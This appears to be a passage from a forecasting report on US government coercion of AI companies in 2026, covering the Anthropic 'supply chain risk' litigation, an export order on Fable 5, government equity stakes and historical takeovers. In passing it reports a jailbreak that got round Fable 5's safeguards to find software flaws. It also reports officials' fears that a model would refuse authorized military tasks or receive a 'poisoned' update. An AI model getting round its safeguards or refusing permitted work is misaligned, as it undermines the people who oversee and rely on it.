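Hegseth had designated Anthropic under both available statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case against the president's order, the ban on contractors and the designation under the defence statute. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the 2018 procurement act.

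Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March suspending all three measures before her. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order. The two sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to decide the case quickly. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach",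 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, before the court had ruled, according to Foretek (2026), *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, mostly favoured Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without a prior hearing. The Pentagon had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the defence statute's definition of a risk, which requires an adversary, and that no statute let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company.

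Lin regarded the official reasons as a pretext, partly because of the DPA threat. If officials had feared sabotage by Anthropic, they would hardly have proposed forcing its product into military systems a few days earlier. The government had also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but after Anthropic produced evidence that it lacked the access to do so, the government cited the risk of a "poisoned" update instead.

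The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 act also covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as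 supply chain risk*.

The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and differences in the wording of the two statutes explain much of the split, but not all of it. Both courts considered largely the same events and disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had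 reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases chosen for their outcome are weak evidence for this prediction, but a split panel and a broad reading of a new statute do make a rehearing more likely than usual.

### What changed in practice

Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within hours of the president's post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it, and the company told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Her injunction removed most of the pressure outside defence, but it did not save Anthropic's military business, because the 2018 designation stayed in force and the Pentagon kept removing Claude from its systems.

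Removing Anthropic's models took months, and the military used them in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report. By early October the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven Smart System, its platform for analysing battlefield data. When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said only that it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses.

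Meanwhile, other officials wanted more from Anthropic. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the NSA reportedly began deploying it. In May, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

The designation failed to change Anthropic's policy. Nine months after the ultimatum, the company still had both limits in place. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, while the designation was in force. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might well have given in.

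### The June order on Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent it. The government therefore caused the eighteen-day suspension.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that let users ask Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in software. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This account comes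 from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the weakness look small.

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March, but when the Commerce Department issued an export order in June, it complied the same day. Part of the reason is legal, since violating an export order carries criminal penalties and courts have little power to review one. The commercial stakes were also higher, because the Pentagon's designation lost Anthropic one group of customers, while the June order took its best product away from all of them. By the end of June the government had obtained promises of cooperation on current and future models, which was more than the Pentagon had got since February.

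### Rehearsal for nationalization or procurement quarrel

Defenders of the Pentagon describe the February dispute as an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he objects that the military cannot make plans that depend on a supplier of critical AI if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The government's demands fit this reading reasonably well. Hegseth wanted different terms for the military's own use of Claude, and he did not ask for shares, a board seat, or a say in Anthropic's research or its sales to the public.

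The Pentagon's methods don't fit the view that it was a buyer who only wanted different terms. Such a buyer could have accepted Amodei's offer of an orderly exit. Hegseth instead threatened to compel the sale, and when that was no longer necessary he tried to cut the company off from every firm that supplies the military. People who see the case as a rehearsal for nationalization can also cite the D.C. Circuit's reading, which would let the Pentagon threaten any frontier AI company with the same designation, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

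On balance, the February dispute was a procurement quarrel in which the government used coercive tools, and it is weak evidence about ownership. The June order is better evidence for the rehearsal reading, because the government was then deciding whether the public could use a commercial product.

Whether the government would go beyond excluding a company in a future dispute probably depends on whether it can find another supplier. In February it could, so it excluded Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. If only one company had a model that the military could not do without, exclusion would hurt the government more than the company, and the DPA would become the more useful threat. Mythos was close to being such a model, but Anthropic was willing to share it, so the government has not yet faced a company that refuses to provide a model it cannot replace.

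### Lessons for a forecast

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DPA order to supply Claude without limits | Threatened 24 February | Never issued |
| President's order to all agencies | 27 February | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | 27 February | Lin held it unlawful |
| Designation under the defence statute | 3 March | Lin held it unlawful |
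| Designation under the 2018 act | 3 March | D.C. Circuit upheld it, rehearing requested |
| Export-control order on two models | 12 June | Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June |

The explicit threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against an AI company over these limits was real evidence that officials were ready to use coercion, but poor evidence of which legal tool they would choose. A forecasting question asked in January about whether the government would invoke the act in this way would have resolved no despite the threat, while a broader question about any coercive measure against a single company would have resolved yes by early March.

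The government also moved faster than most forecasts are updated. The president's order came three days after the ultimatum, and in June Anthropic had only hours to comply. Lin's injunction came 27 days after the president's post, which is quick for a court. The D.C. Circuit took until late September, after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed, so even a win for Anthropic there would have come too late to prevent the removal.

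The rulings offer limited guidance on nationalization. The judges decided when the government may stop buying from a company and how far it may punish one, but not whether it may force a company to supply a model, since Hegseth never issued that order. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim, based partly on the steel seizure case, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. However, the president's order told agencies to stop using Anthropic's product and did not take any property from the company.

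It is hard to derive a base rate from these events. If the frontier companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, two coercive episodes in 2026 make 0.4 per company for the year, or zero if Anthropic is excluded. The episodes are not independent, because the same administration acted both times against a company that the president had called "radical left". The rate for a company on good terms with the White House is therefore probably much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero, given that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June when officials merely asked.

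## Equity stakes and rescues as a route to control

The government never asked for shares in its disputes with Anthropic, but it has been acquiring them in other industries since 2025. By the summer of 2026, President Trump and OpenAI were both talking about the government taking shares in AI companies. Minority holdings have so far given the government little formal say over companies. It gained far more say in 2008 and 2009, when it rescued companies that could no longer borrow and replaced their chief executives.

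### What a shareholding buys

An ordinary share usually carries one vote in electing directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, so a holder of 10% can at most swing a close vote. Preferred shares pay dividends before ordinary shares do and usually carry no vote unless the company misses dividend payments. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, and its holder gets no votes until they buy the shares. A board seat gives a director access to confidential plans, but the director owes a legal duty to the company rather than to whoever nominated them.

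At several frontier AI companies, owning most of the shares would not give the government control. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him most of the votes at Meta, so he could outvote the government even if it bought every Meta share on the stock market. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors. To take control, the government would have to change these arrangements as well as buy the shares.

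The government has often taken stakes in companies in exchange for something other than new money. According to CBS News, the Energy Department let Lithium Americas, a mining developer, put off loan payments in exchange for warrants for 5% of the company. Trilogy Metals gave up a stake in return for approval of the access road its Alaskan mine needed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*.

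### The Intel deal

On 22 August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The government had already awarded Intel all this money. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon.

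Intel issued 274.6 million of the shares when the deal closed five days later. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, and the department receives them as it makes the Secure Enclave payments, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the signing. The department also received a five-year warrant to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel can still sell the foundry, but the warrant would then cost its other shareholders roughly $20 billion at mid-2026 share prices.

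The US government's shares in Intel carry votes, but the Commerce Department must cast them as Intel's board recommends. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the shares would be non-voting, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The department may vote as it likes on proposals that would breach the agreement, hamper Intel's ability to comply with it, or materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could be broad, since a future administration might describe almost any dispute with Intel as harming that relationship. The government has no board seat and no special right to information.

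The deal also removed conditions that Intel had accepted with its grants. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing, the company no longer had to reach project milestones before receiving money, share cash from very profitable projects, or follow workforce policies beyond those the law requires. Limits on expansion in certain foreign countries remained. The government therefore gained shares and a possible profit, but gave up some of its contractual control over what Intel did with the money.

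Intel's board doubted that it could refuse. Days before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and he later said that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job", according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers that a shareholder lawsuit has since revealed. In them, a Commerce Department lawyer warns Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief hears that "rejection will have consequences". Intel's side prepared these papers, and the full meeting notes remain sealed. If the papers are accurate, the government had considerable power over Intel before it owned any shares.

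### The golden share in US Steel

The government's golden share in US Steel gives it more control than its Intel holding does, although the golden share carries no claim on profits. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed the president's approval to buy US Steel, because the government can block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. The companies granted the golden share in June 2025 to get that approval. The president can now veto plant closures, a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh, the transfer of production abroad and cuts to promised investment. He can also appoint an independent director.

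The government used this influence within months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick reportedly told the chief executive that the president would exercise his veto, and the company dropped the plan.

A veto would let the government block a company's decision but not impose a different one. At an AI company, it might cover the sale of the business, the transfer of model weights abroad or the release of a new model. The government could ask for a veto if the company needed official approval, most obviously for a large foreign investment. OpenAI might need such approval because investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were expected to be the largest participants in its autumn 2026 funding round, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*.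 Their investment could trigger a national security review if it gave them a board seat or access to sensitive technology.

### Stakes in 41 companies

By early December 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes these deals, had counted 41 companies in which the administration had acquired or announced a stake, up from about 20 in June. Cato's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* classifies 22 of the deals as announced, 15 as closed and 4 as partly closed. The Commerce Department arranged deals with 27 of the companies, mostly in minerals, chips, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The count excludes stakes in a single project and investments by the US International Development Finance Corporation, which Congress authorized to buy shares in 2018.

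A February count estimated the total cost at $10 billion. A later Fortune investigation found commitments of about $26.7 billion across some 30 deals, according to Dagens' *Billions gone missing*. Fortune also found that some of the quantum computing deals were still close to preliminary terms.

Congress has not passed a law specifically for these purchases. The administration relies on laws that allow grants, loans and loosely defined "other transactions". According to the Cato Institute's *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation*, none of these laws expressly lets the administration take shares in a private company, and Congress rejected such a power when it wrote the CHIPS Act. Companies that have agreed to a deal have little reason to sue, so courts have had few chances to rule. Still, Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a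 later administration might find the transaction void.

The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the Pentagon express authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. AI developers are not on the list, so the bill would do little to help a president who wanted shares in OpenAI.

### Proposals for AI companies

OpenAI suggested a government stake before the president did. It first approached the White House more than a year before June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). On 4 June 2026 the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies about voluntarily ceding shares to the government. Trump said the next day that he would look into it, and told reporters that such a partnership "would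 be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). That morning David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had attacked the idea of nationalizing AI.

The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI's executives had proposed a 5% government stake to officials. A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation and $62.5 billion at its November valuation. The talks were at an early stage when the report appeared, and the plan might need an act of Congress. No transfer had taken place by early December.

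Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 2 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans dividends, votes and representation on company boards. A fund that held exactly half of a company would fall just short of the majority that most definitions of nationalization require, but it would probably dominate if the other shareholders were divided. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan noted that Trump said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, but a 50% stake with votes would give the government much more control than a passive 5% stake.

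Trump's remarks about Nvidia are vaguer. On 23 November he told CNBC that he "would have loved" a stake but did not want to be sued, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Mint (2026) reported that he also told the New York Post it was "probably not too late". On 1 December Semafor reported that he had raised the idea privately but not with Nvidia, and that senior officials thought his comments "should be taken seriously".

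The government could not acquire a stake in Nvidia the way it did in Intel, because it has no comparable grants to convert into shares (The Business Times, *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*). Nvidia was worth around $4 trillion in late November, so a 10% stake would cost about $400 billion. The administration would have to get a large appropriation from Congress, take a much smaller stake, or find a company willing to give up shares in return for something else.

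### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

The government had already influenced who ran Nvidia without owning any of it. On 11 November 2026 Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, after he admitted an affair with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 17 November the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back. But they voted unanimously to reinstate him on 22 November, according to company filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

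CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang, directors and their lawyers over the weekend before the vote. The directors learned that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not treat his return as a problem. They asked for the attorney general himself to confirm that Huang was not under investigation. Trump said afterwards that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

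Trump may have exaggerated his part. The directors had already told the White House privately that they were serious about rehiring Huang, and Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion in market value since the scandal broke. Still, they could hardly reappoint him while the government might charge him or declare him a security risk, and only the government could settle that doubt. Horowitz's critical opinion column, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, also cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to pressure the board.

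### The rescues of 2008

A failing AI company would be much cheaper to buy than a successful one, and its directors would have less power to refuse. A rescue usually begins when lenders stop renewing a company's debts and new investors stay away. Officials then decide whether to let the company fail. Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'* (2026) cites a 2010 description by Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, of a too-big-to-fail company as one whose disorderly collapse would harm the wider economy far more than it would cost to prevent. If the government steps in, it can set conditions that the company would reject in better times.

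AIG, an insurer, had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not produce the collateral its customers demanded. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion in exchange for a claim to 79.9% of its equity. Ten days earlier, the regulator of the mortgage guarantor Fannie Mae had put that company into conservatorship, a legal status in which the regulator takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders. Congress had expanded the regulator's power to do this only that July.

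The government gained control of General Motors more gradually. After the Senate failed to pass a rescue in December 2008, President Bush lent the carmaker $13.4 billion from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress had created mainly for banks. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected the company's recovery plan and made its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. At that point the government was only a lender. It acquired a majority stake in July, after the company had filed for bankruptcy.

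| Company | Government's stake | Main conditions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 79.9%, later about 92% | New chief executive, sale of businesses to repay the loans | Sold its last shares in December 2012, with a gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors | About 60% | New chief executive, bankruptcy, cuts to debt and factories | Sold its last shares in December 2013, with a loss of roughly $10 billion |
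| Fannie Mae | Preferred shares and warrants for 79.9% | Regulator in control, new chief executive, from 2012 nearly all profits to the Treasury | Still in conservatorship in late 2025 |

The government intended all three interventions to be temporary, and it ended its involvement in AIG and General Motors within about five years. It also limited its role at General Motors, where officials said they would vote on major questions such as the choice of directors and leave daily management alone. Fannie Mae's profits went to the Treasury, and successive administrations could not agree on what should replace the conservatorship, so it lasted more than seventeen years.

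A president could not repeat the AIG rescue in the same way today. Since 2010, the law has required the Federal Reserve to make emergency loans through programmes open to many borrowers, which rules out a loan designed for one company. The Treasury's power to make new TARP investments has also expired. Defense Production Act funding on the scale an AI company would need would normally require Congress's approval. House Democrats drafted a resolution in October 2026 against using public money to save AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Their party will control both chambers from January.

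Officials might also avoid taking a stake by finding a private buyer. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Microsoft, Amazon or Google could similarly buy a failing frontier AI company, if competition authorities allowed it. A failed bank can interrupt payments across the economy within a day, whereas a failed AI developer would leave behind models and data centres that another company could run. The pressure for public ownership would be stronger if only foreign buyers had enough cash.

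### AI funding in autumn 2026

Investors became more cautious about AI in October 2026. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 6.65%, its worst month since March 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after investors resisted the price and some reduced their commitments. Rai (2026) adds in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* that some investors were tired after several huge funding rounds and wanted to see how Anthropic's listing went. OpenAI received the first installment, about $11 billion, on 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by inshe.tv.

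These are not the figures of a company close to failure. OpenAI's new valuation was still nearly 50% above the $852 billion it reached in March. Anthropic achieved a value well above the $1.2–1.3 trillion that potential investors were discussing before its listing.

Some of the companies that supply computing power were in worse financial shape. CoreWeave, a cloud provider in which Nvidia has invested, had about $50 billion of debt. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that the price of insurance against its default had risen to 13.14% of the insured debt a year (1,314 basis points). Under the conventional assumption that creditors recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a default hazard of about 22% a year (13.14% divided by the 60% they would lose). The true hazard is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

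A default at CoreWeave could spread to other AI companies. Nvidia has disclosed guarantees with a maximum exposure of $118 billion, and AI companies often invest in their own customers, who borrow to buy more computing power. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran described Anthropic, OpenAI and the rest of the industry as "all connected at the hip". If the government lent CoreWeave money to keep its data centres running, it might get a claim on their computing power in return. That would give officials influence over AI developers even if the government owned no stake in them.

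The chance of a takeover through a rescue is the product of three chances: that a frontier AI company gets into serious financial trouble, that the government then rescues it, and that the rescue gives the government majority or comprehensive control. If a forecaster puts these at 15% over five years, 30%, and 40%, the chance of a takeover is 1.8%. If a crash raised the first figure to 50%, it would be 6%. The other two figures might also change, because a crash across the whole industry would make a private buyer harder to find.

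### Whether small stakes grow into control

Neither the Cato Institute nor CBS News reports any of the administration's minority stakes growing into a majority. This is weak evidence because the stakes are so recent. If the 15 closed deals are a year old on average, that is 15 company-years without such a change. Even if each stake had an 18% chance per year of becoming a majority, none would have done so about one time in twenty, so the record rules out little beyond very high rates.

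Trump would like larger stakes. He told Fortune that he "should have asked for more" from Intel. In July 2026 Lutnick sought 51% of Pure Lithium, a battery startup, according to a Reuters investigation described by the Cato Institute. The company offered 9.9%, but the Commerce Department insisted on 51%, and Pure Lithium walked away. Officials sought control from the start instead of building up from a small stake. The startup could refuse because it had other potential partners and no federal grant at risk.

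During the financial crisis, the Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks through TARP's main bank programme. It mostly bought preferred shares without ordinary votes, and the great majority of these investments never gave it control. At Citigroup, it converted part of its holding into about a third of the ordinary shares in 2009, then sold them all by the end of 2010. It took a majority stake in GMAC, General Motors' former lending arm, through TARP's separate programme for the car industry. The Treasury first bought preferred shares in GMAC in December 2008 and added money as losses continued. It owned 56% of the company by the end of 2009 and about 74% by the end of 2010, and it did not sell its last shares until December 2014.

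Both stakes grew because the companies were short of capital. A profitable AI company that gave the government 5% would resemble the hundreds of banks where the Treasury stayed passive, unless the company later ran out of money. The shares could still make a later intervention easier. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, called the government's stakes in the AI supply chain a possible "point of leverage for a future president of either party", according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*. A president who inherited a stake could sell it, threaten to sell it or ask Congress to attach new rights to it, without first having to argue that the government should own part of an AI company.

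## What past takeovers and strategic technologies show

The 2008 rescues gave the government control of companies that could no longer borrow. In both world wars, it took control of companies because it needed what they produced and feared that the supply would stop. It has also led the development of several strategic technologies, most famously the atomic bomb, without taking over any company. Writers on AI often cite the takeovers and the bomb together, but the takeovers are evidence about whether the government would take control of OpenAI or Anthropic, while the bomb is evidence about whether it would build advanced AI itself.

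### The railroads, 1917–1920

By December 1917, President Woodrow Wilson had to choose between two ways of unifying the railroads. According to Financial History (2024), he could suspend most of the antitrust laws and let the companies operate as one organization, or take possession of the whole system. The companies had been trying to coordinate voluntarily since the United States entered the First World War in April, without much success. In February, more than 145,000 loaded freight cars had already been stuck in eastern terminals, according to Financial History, and military traffic to the Atlantic ports then made the congestion worse.

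Wilson took possession of the railroads on 28 December 1917. A clause in the Army's spending act of August 1916 already let the president take control of "any system or systems of transportation" in time of war. The Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* reproduces the clause. Congress did not settle how to pay the owners until March 1918, almost three months after the takeover.

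William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary and Wilson's son-in-law, became director general of the railroads and relied on experienced railroad executives to run them. The owners kept their shares. The Federal Control Act (US Congress, 1918) offered each company its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept any income above that sum and covered shortfalls from a $500 million fund. A company that disputed the amount could receive up to 90% of the estimate while it argued its case before a board of referees and then the Court of Claims. The act also barred companies from raising dividends above their earlier rate without the president's approval, and provided for the lines to be returned in substantially as good repair as before.

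*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) recounts that the railroads and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the takeover. Years of mismanagement and tight rate regulation had left the railroads in poor shape, and many executives preferred coordination to competition. McAdoo raised rates by 28%, but also raised wages and extended the eight-hour day to all railroad workers, and the system ran at a substantial deficit.

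Congress had limited federal control to 21 months after the peace treaty took effect and declared that the act implied nothing about future ownership. When the war ended, the railroads were in no hurry to take their lines back, and the unions wanted government control to continue. The shippers, who were paying the higher rates, wanted it to end. The Senate passed a bill to merge the industry into a single entity, but the House resisted. Wilson forced a decision by announcing that he would return the lines on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of federal control. Congress sent them back with a two-year guarantee of a 5.5% return, according to Janson and Yoo.

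### The telephone and telegraph network, 1918–1919

The telephone system was working adequately when the government took it over. Since 1913, Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the Post Office to own the telephone and telegraph systems, but Congress had shown little interest. A bill for permanent government operation, introduced in January 1918, died in committee.

The war gave Burleson a better argument. Telegraph workers were threatening to strike against Western Union, and he warned Congress that a strike could paralyse military communications and that spies might use private wires. A new bill, introduced on 27 June, limited government control to the duration of the war. Wilson endorsed it, the House passed it by 222 votes to 4, and Wilson signed it on 16 July. To win over doubters, he had assured them he would use the power only if the telegraph workers struck. The union called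 off its strike, but Wilson ordered the takeover anyway on 22 July.

The resolution let the President take control of telephone systems "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense" (GovInfo, 1918). Such wording leaves courts little to review. When state regulators challenged the telephone rates that the government later set, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the government.

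The Post Office had almost nobody who could run a telephone network. On 1 August, Burleson ordered every officer and employee to carry on as before. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, had told colleagues he felt helpless, but he soon became Burleson's confidential adviser. From January 1919, a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the network. Burleson was much harsher with managers who defied him. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its Atlantic cables with those of Western Union, its main rival, he put Western Union's president in charge of them. The company kept resisting, so he removed its officers and directors from control.

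AT&T benefited from the year of government control. The contract preserved its dividend of $8 a share and made the government responsible for losses. Burleson approved about $50 million in rate increases, an installation fee that AT&T had long wanted, and 34 mergers between competing telephone businesses, which a 1913 antitrust settlement had restricted. The network still lost money. Janson and Yoo report that the government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million. purple motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* puts the final payment to AT&T's Bell System at $9.2 million, equal to 13% of the system's other income in 1919.

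Most other groups turned against government control. Customers had expected lower prices, the states had lost their power over rates, and the unions found the government a tougher opponent than AT&T. James Aswell, who had sponsored the resolution in the House, said he owed Congress an apology if government control meant higher rates. The government returned the companies' property on 31 July 1919, exactly a year after the takeover.

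Janson and Yoo infer that governments struggle to manage industries with fast-changing technology and a constant need for capital. AT&T needed about $150 of investment for each new telephone and installed 168,000 of them in the first quarter of 1919, for a total of about $25 million. Frontier AI companies fit this description even better. The difficulty of managing such an industry explains why the government gave the network back after a year, but it did not stop Wilson and Burleson from taking it.

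### Factory seizures in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the government mostly seized single companies or plants rather than whole industries. It made more than four dozen seizures in labour disputes alone, according to an article that WestExec quotes. It usually acted because workers went on strike or an employer refused to accept a ruling by the federal board that settled wartime labour disputes.

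In June 1941, before the country was at war, President Franklin Roosevelt sent the Army into a strikebound North American Aviation plant in California, relying mainly on his constitutional powers. The Army held the plant for about three weeks. Later seizure orders cited the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, whose seizure power Congress extended to labour disputes in 1943 through the Smith-Connally Act. One typical order told the War Department to let managers continue their work "to the maximum degree possible". *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944) put eight companies in and around Toledo, Ohio, under the department's control, including Willys-Overland, which made jeeps.

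Owners of seized businesses usually kept their profits and received no separate payment, because the business carried on much as before. If the government's decisions caused a loss, the owner could sue. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay a mining company $2,241 for a wage increase that officials had imposed during a seizure.

The Smith-Connally Act required the government to return a seized plant within 60 days of restoring normal production, so most seizures lasted weeks or months. Not all seizures concerned labour. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker that was far behind on deliveries, installed new managers and returned the company about a month later. The government kept General Aniline & Film, a German-owned chemical maker, much longer, seizing it in 1942 and selling it in 1965.

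Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, put up the most famous resistance. Its workers struck on 12 April 1944, and Roosevelt ordered the commerce secretary to seize its Chicago facilities on 25 April, as Lawfare recounts. Soldiers carried the chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The company's lawyers argued that the Smith-Connally Act covered plants equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining" and that a retailer had no such plants. A district judge accepted this argument in January 1945, after a second seizure. An appeals court rejected it in June, and the government returned the business before the Supreme Court could decide. The government held the business for most of a year even though the company had a plausible legal case.

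President Truman also used the 1916 railroad clause, 34 years after Congress wrote it. In August 1950, during the Korean War, he seized the railroads to prevent a strike, and the Army nominally ran them until May 1952. He still held them when the Supreme Court heard the steel case, which he lost partly because he had no comparable statute for steel mills.

### Government leadership without a takeover

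The government can lead a technology's development without displacing anyone. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined 35 American innovations. It called a project government-led if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the result. By that definition, the government led 78% of the very expensive projects, 63% of the ambitious scientific ones and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses. The government led 40% of the general-purpose technologies, such as the computer, and 23% of past advances in AI.

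Each group contains so few innovations that reclassifying one could move a percentage by about ten points, but the ordering is still informative. Governments tend to lead when the cost is enormous or the payoff uncertain, while private companies tend to lead when they expect to make money. In most of the government-led cases, officials worked through a contractor or consortium rather than their own laboratory.

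### The atomic bomb and the Atomic Energy Act

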